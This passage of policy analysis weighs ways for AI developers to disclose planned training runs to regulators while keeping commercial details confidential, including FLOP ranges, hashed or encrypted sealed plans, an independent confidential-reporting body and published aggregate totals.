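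Reporting a range would keep the exact figure secret. If the invented developer reported only that its run would use between 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP, a rival who knew the model's size could conclude only that the developer had between 17 and 167 trillion tokens of data. But a run in that range could take anywhere from 29 to 289 days on the declared cluster, so an inspector could no longer tell whether the chips had time for a second, undeclared run. The developer could report a range beforehand and disclose the exact total after training, when rivals would gain less from it.

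A sealed record would keep the full plan secret until there was a reason to open it. The developer could file a hash of the plan, as described earlier, and produce the original after an incident. It should add a long random string to the plan before hashing it, because otherwise someone could work out a short entry, such as the number of FLOP, by hashing every likely value and looking for a match. The recipient couldn't read the plan and ask questions about it before the run, so a hash would help only with later accountability. An encrypted copy would be more flexible if the agency and a court each held half the key, because together they could open it in an emergency even if the developer refused.

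An independent organisation could hold and read the plan without passing it on. For example, NASA doesn't regulate airlines, but since 1976 it has collected confidential safety reports from pilots and others, removed identifying details and shared the lessons. An evaluator or auditor could do something similar for training runs and alert the government only to specific problems. This would suit developers who distrust the government, but officials would have to trust the organisation's judgement. The organisation would also need good security, and a court could still order it to hand over its files.

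Published totals would tell the public how much training lay ahead without naming developers, but they conceal individual plans poorly when there are few developers. If three developers plan one run each and the government publishes a total of 9 × 10^26 FLOP, a developer planning 3 × 10^26 knows that its two rivals plan 6 × 10^26 between them. Annual totals published after the runs had finished would hide individual plans better, but would not give the public advance notice.

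Combining these options would lose less than using any one alone. The hypothetical developer could give the agency a start date, a range for the size, the site's security status and a test schedule. An evaluator working inside the company could read the data and method sections and check them against a sealed copy held by the agency. No single leak would then expose the whole plan. The main loss is that each evaluator would see only one company's methods, so nobody would notice if three developers were about to try the same dangerous technique.
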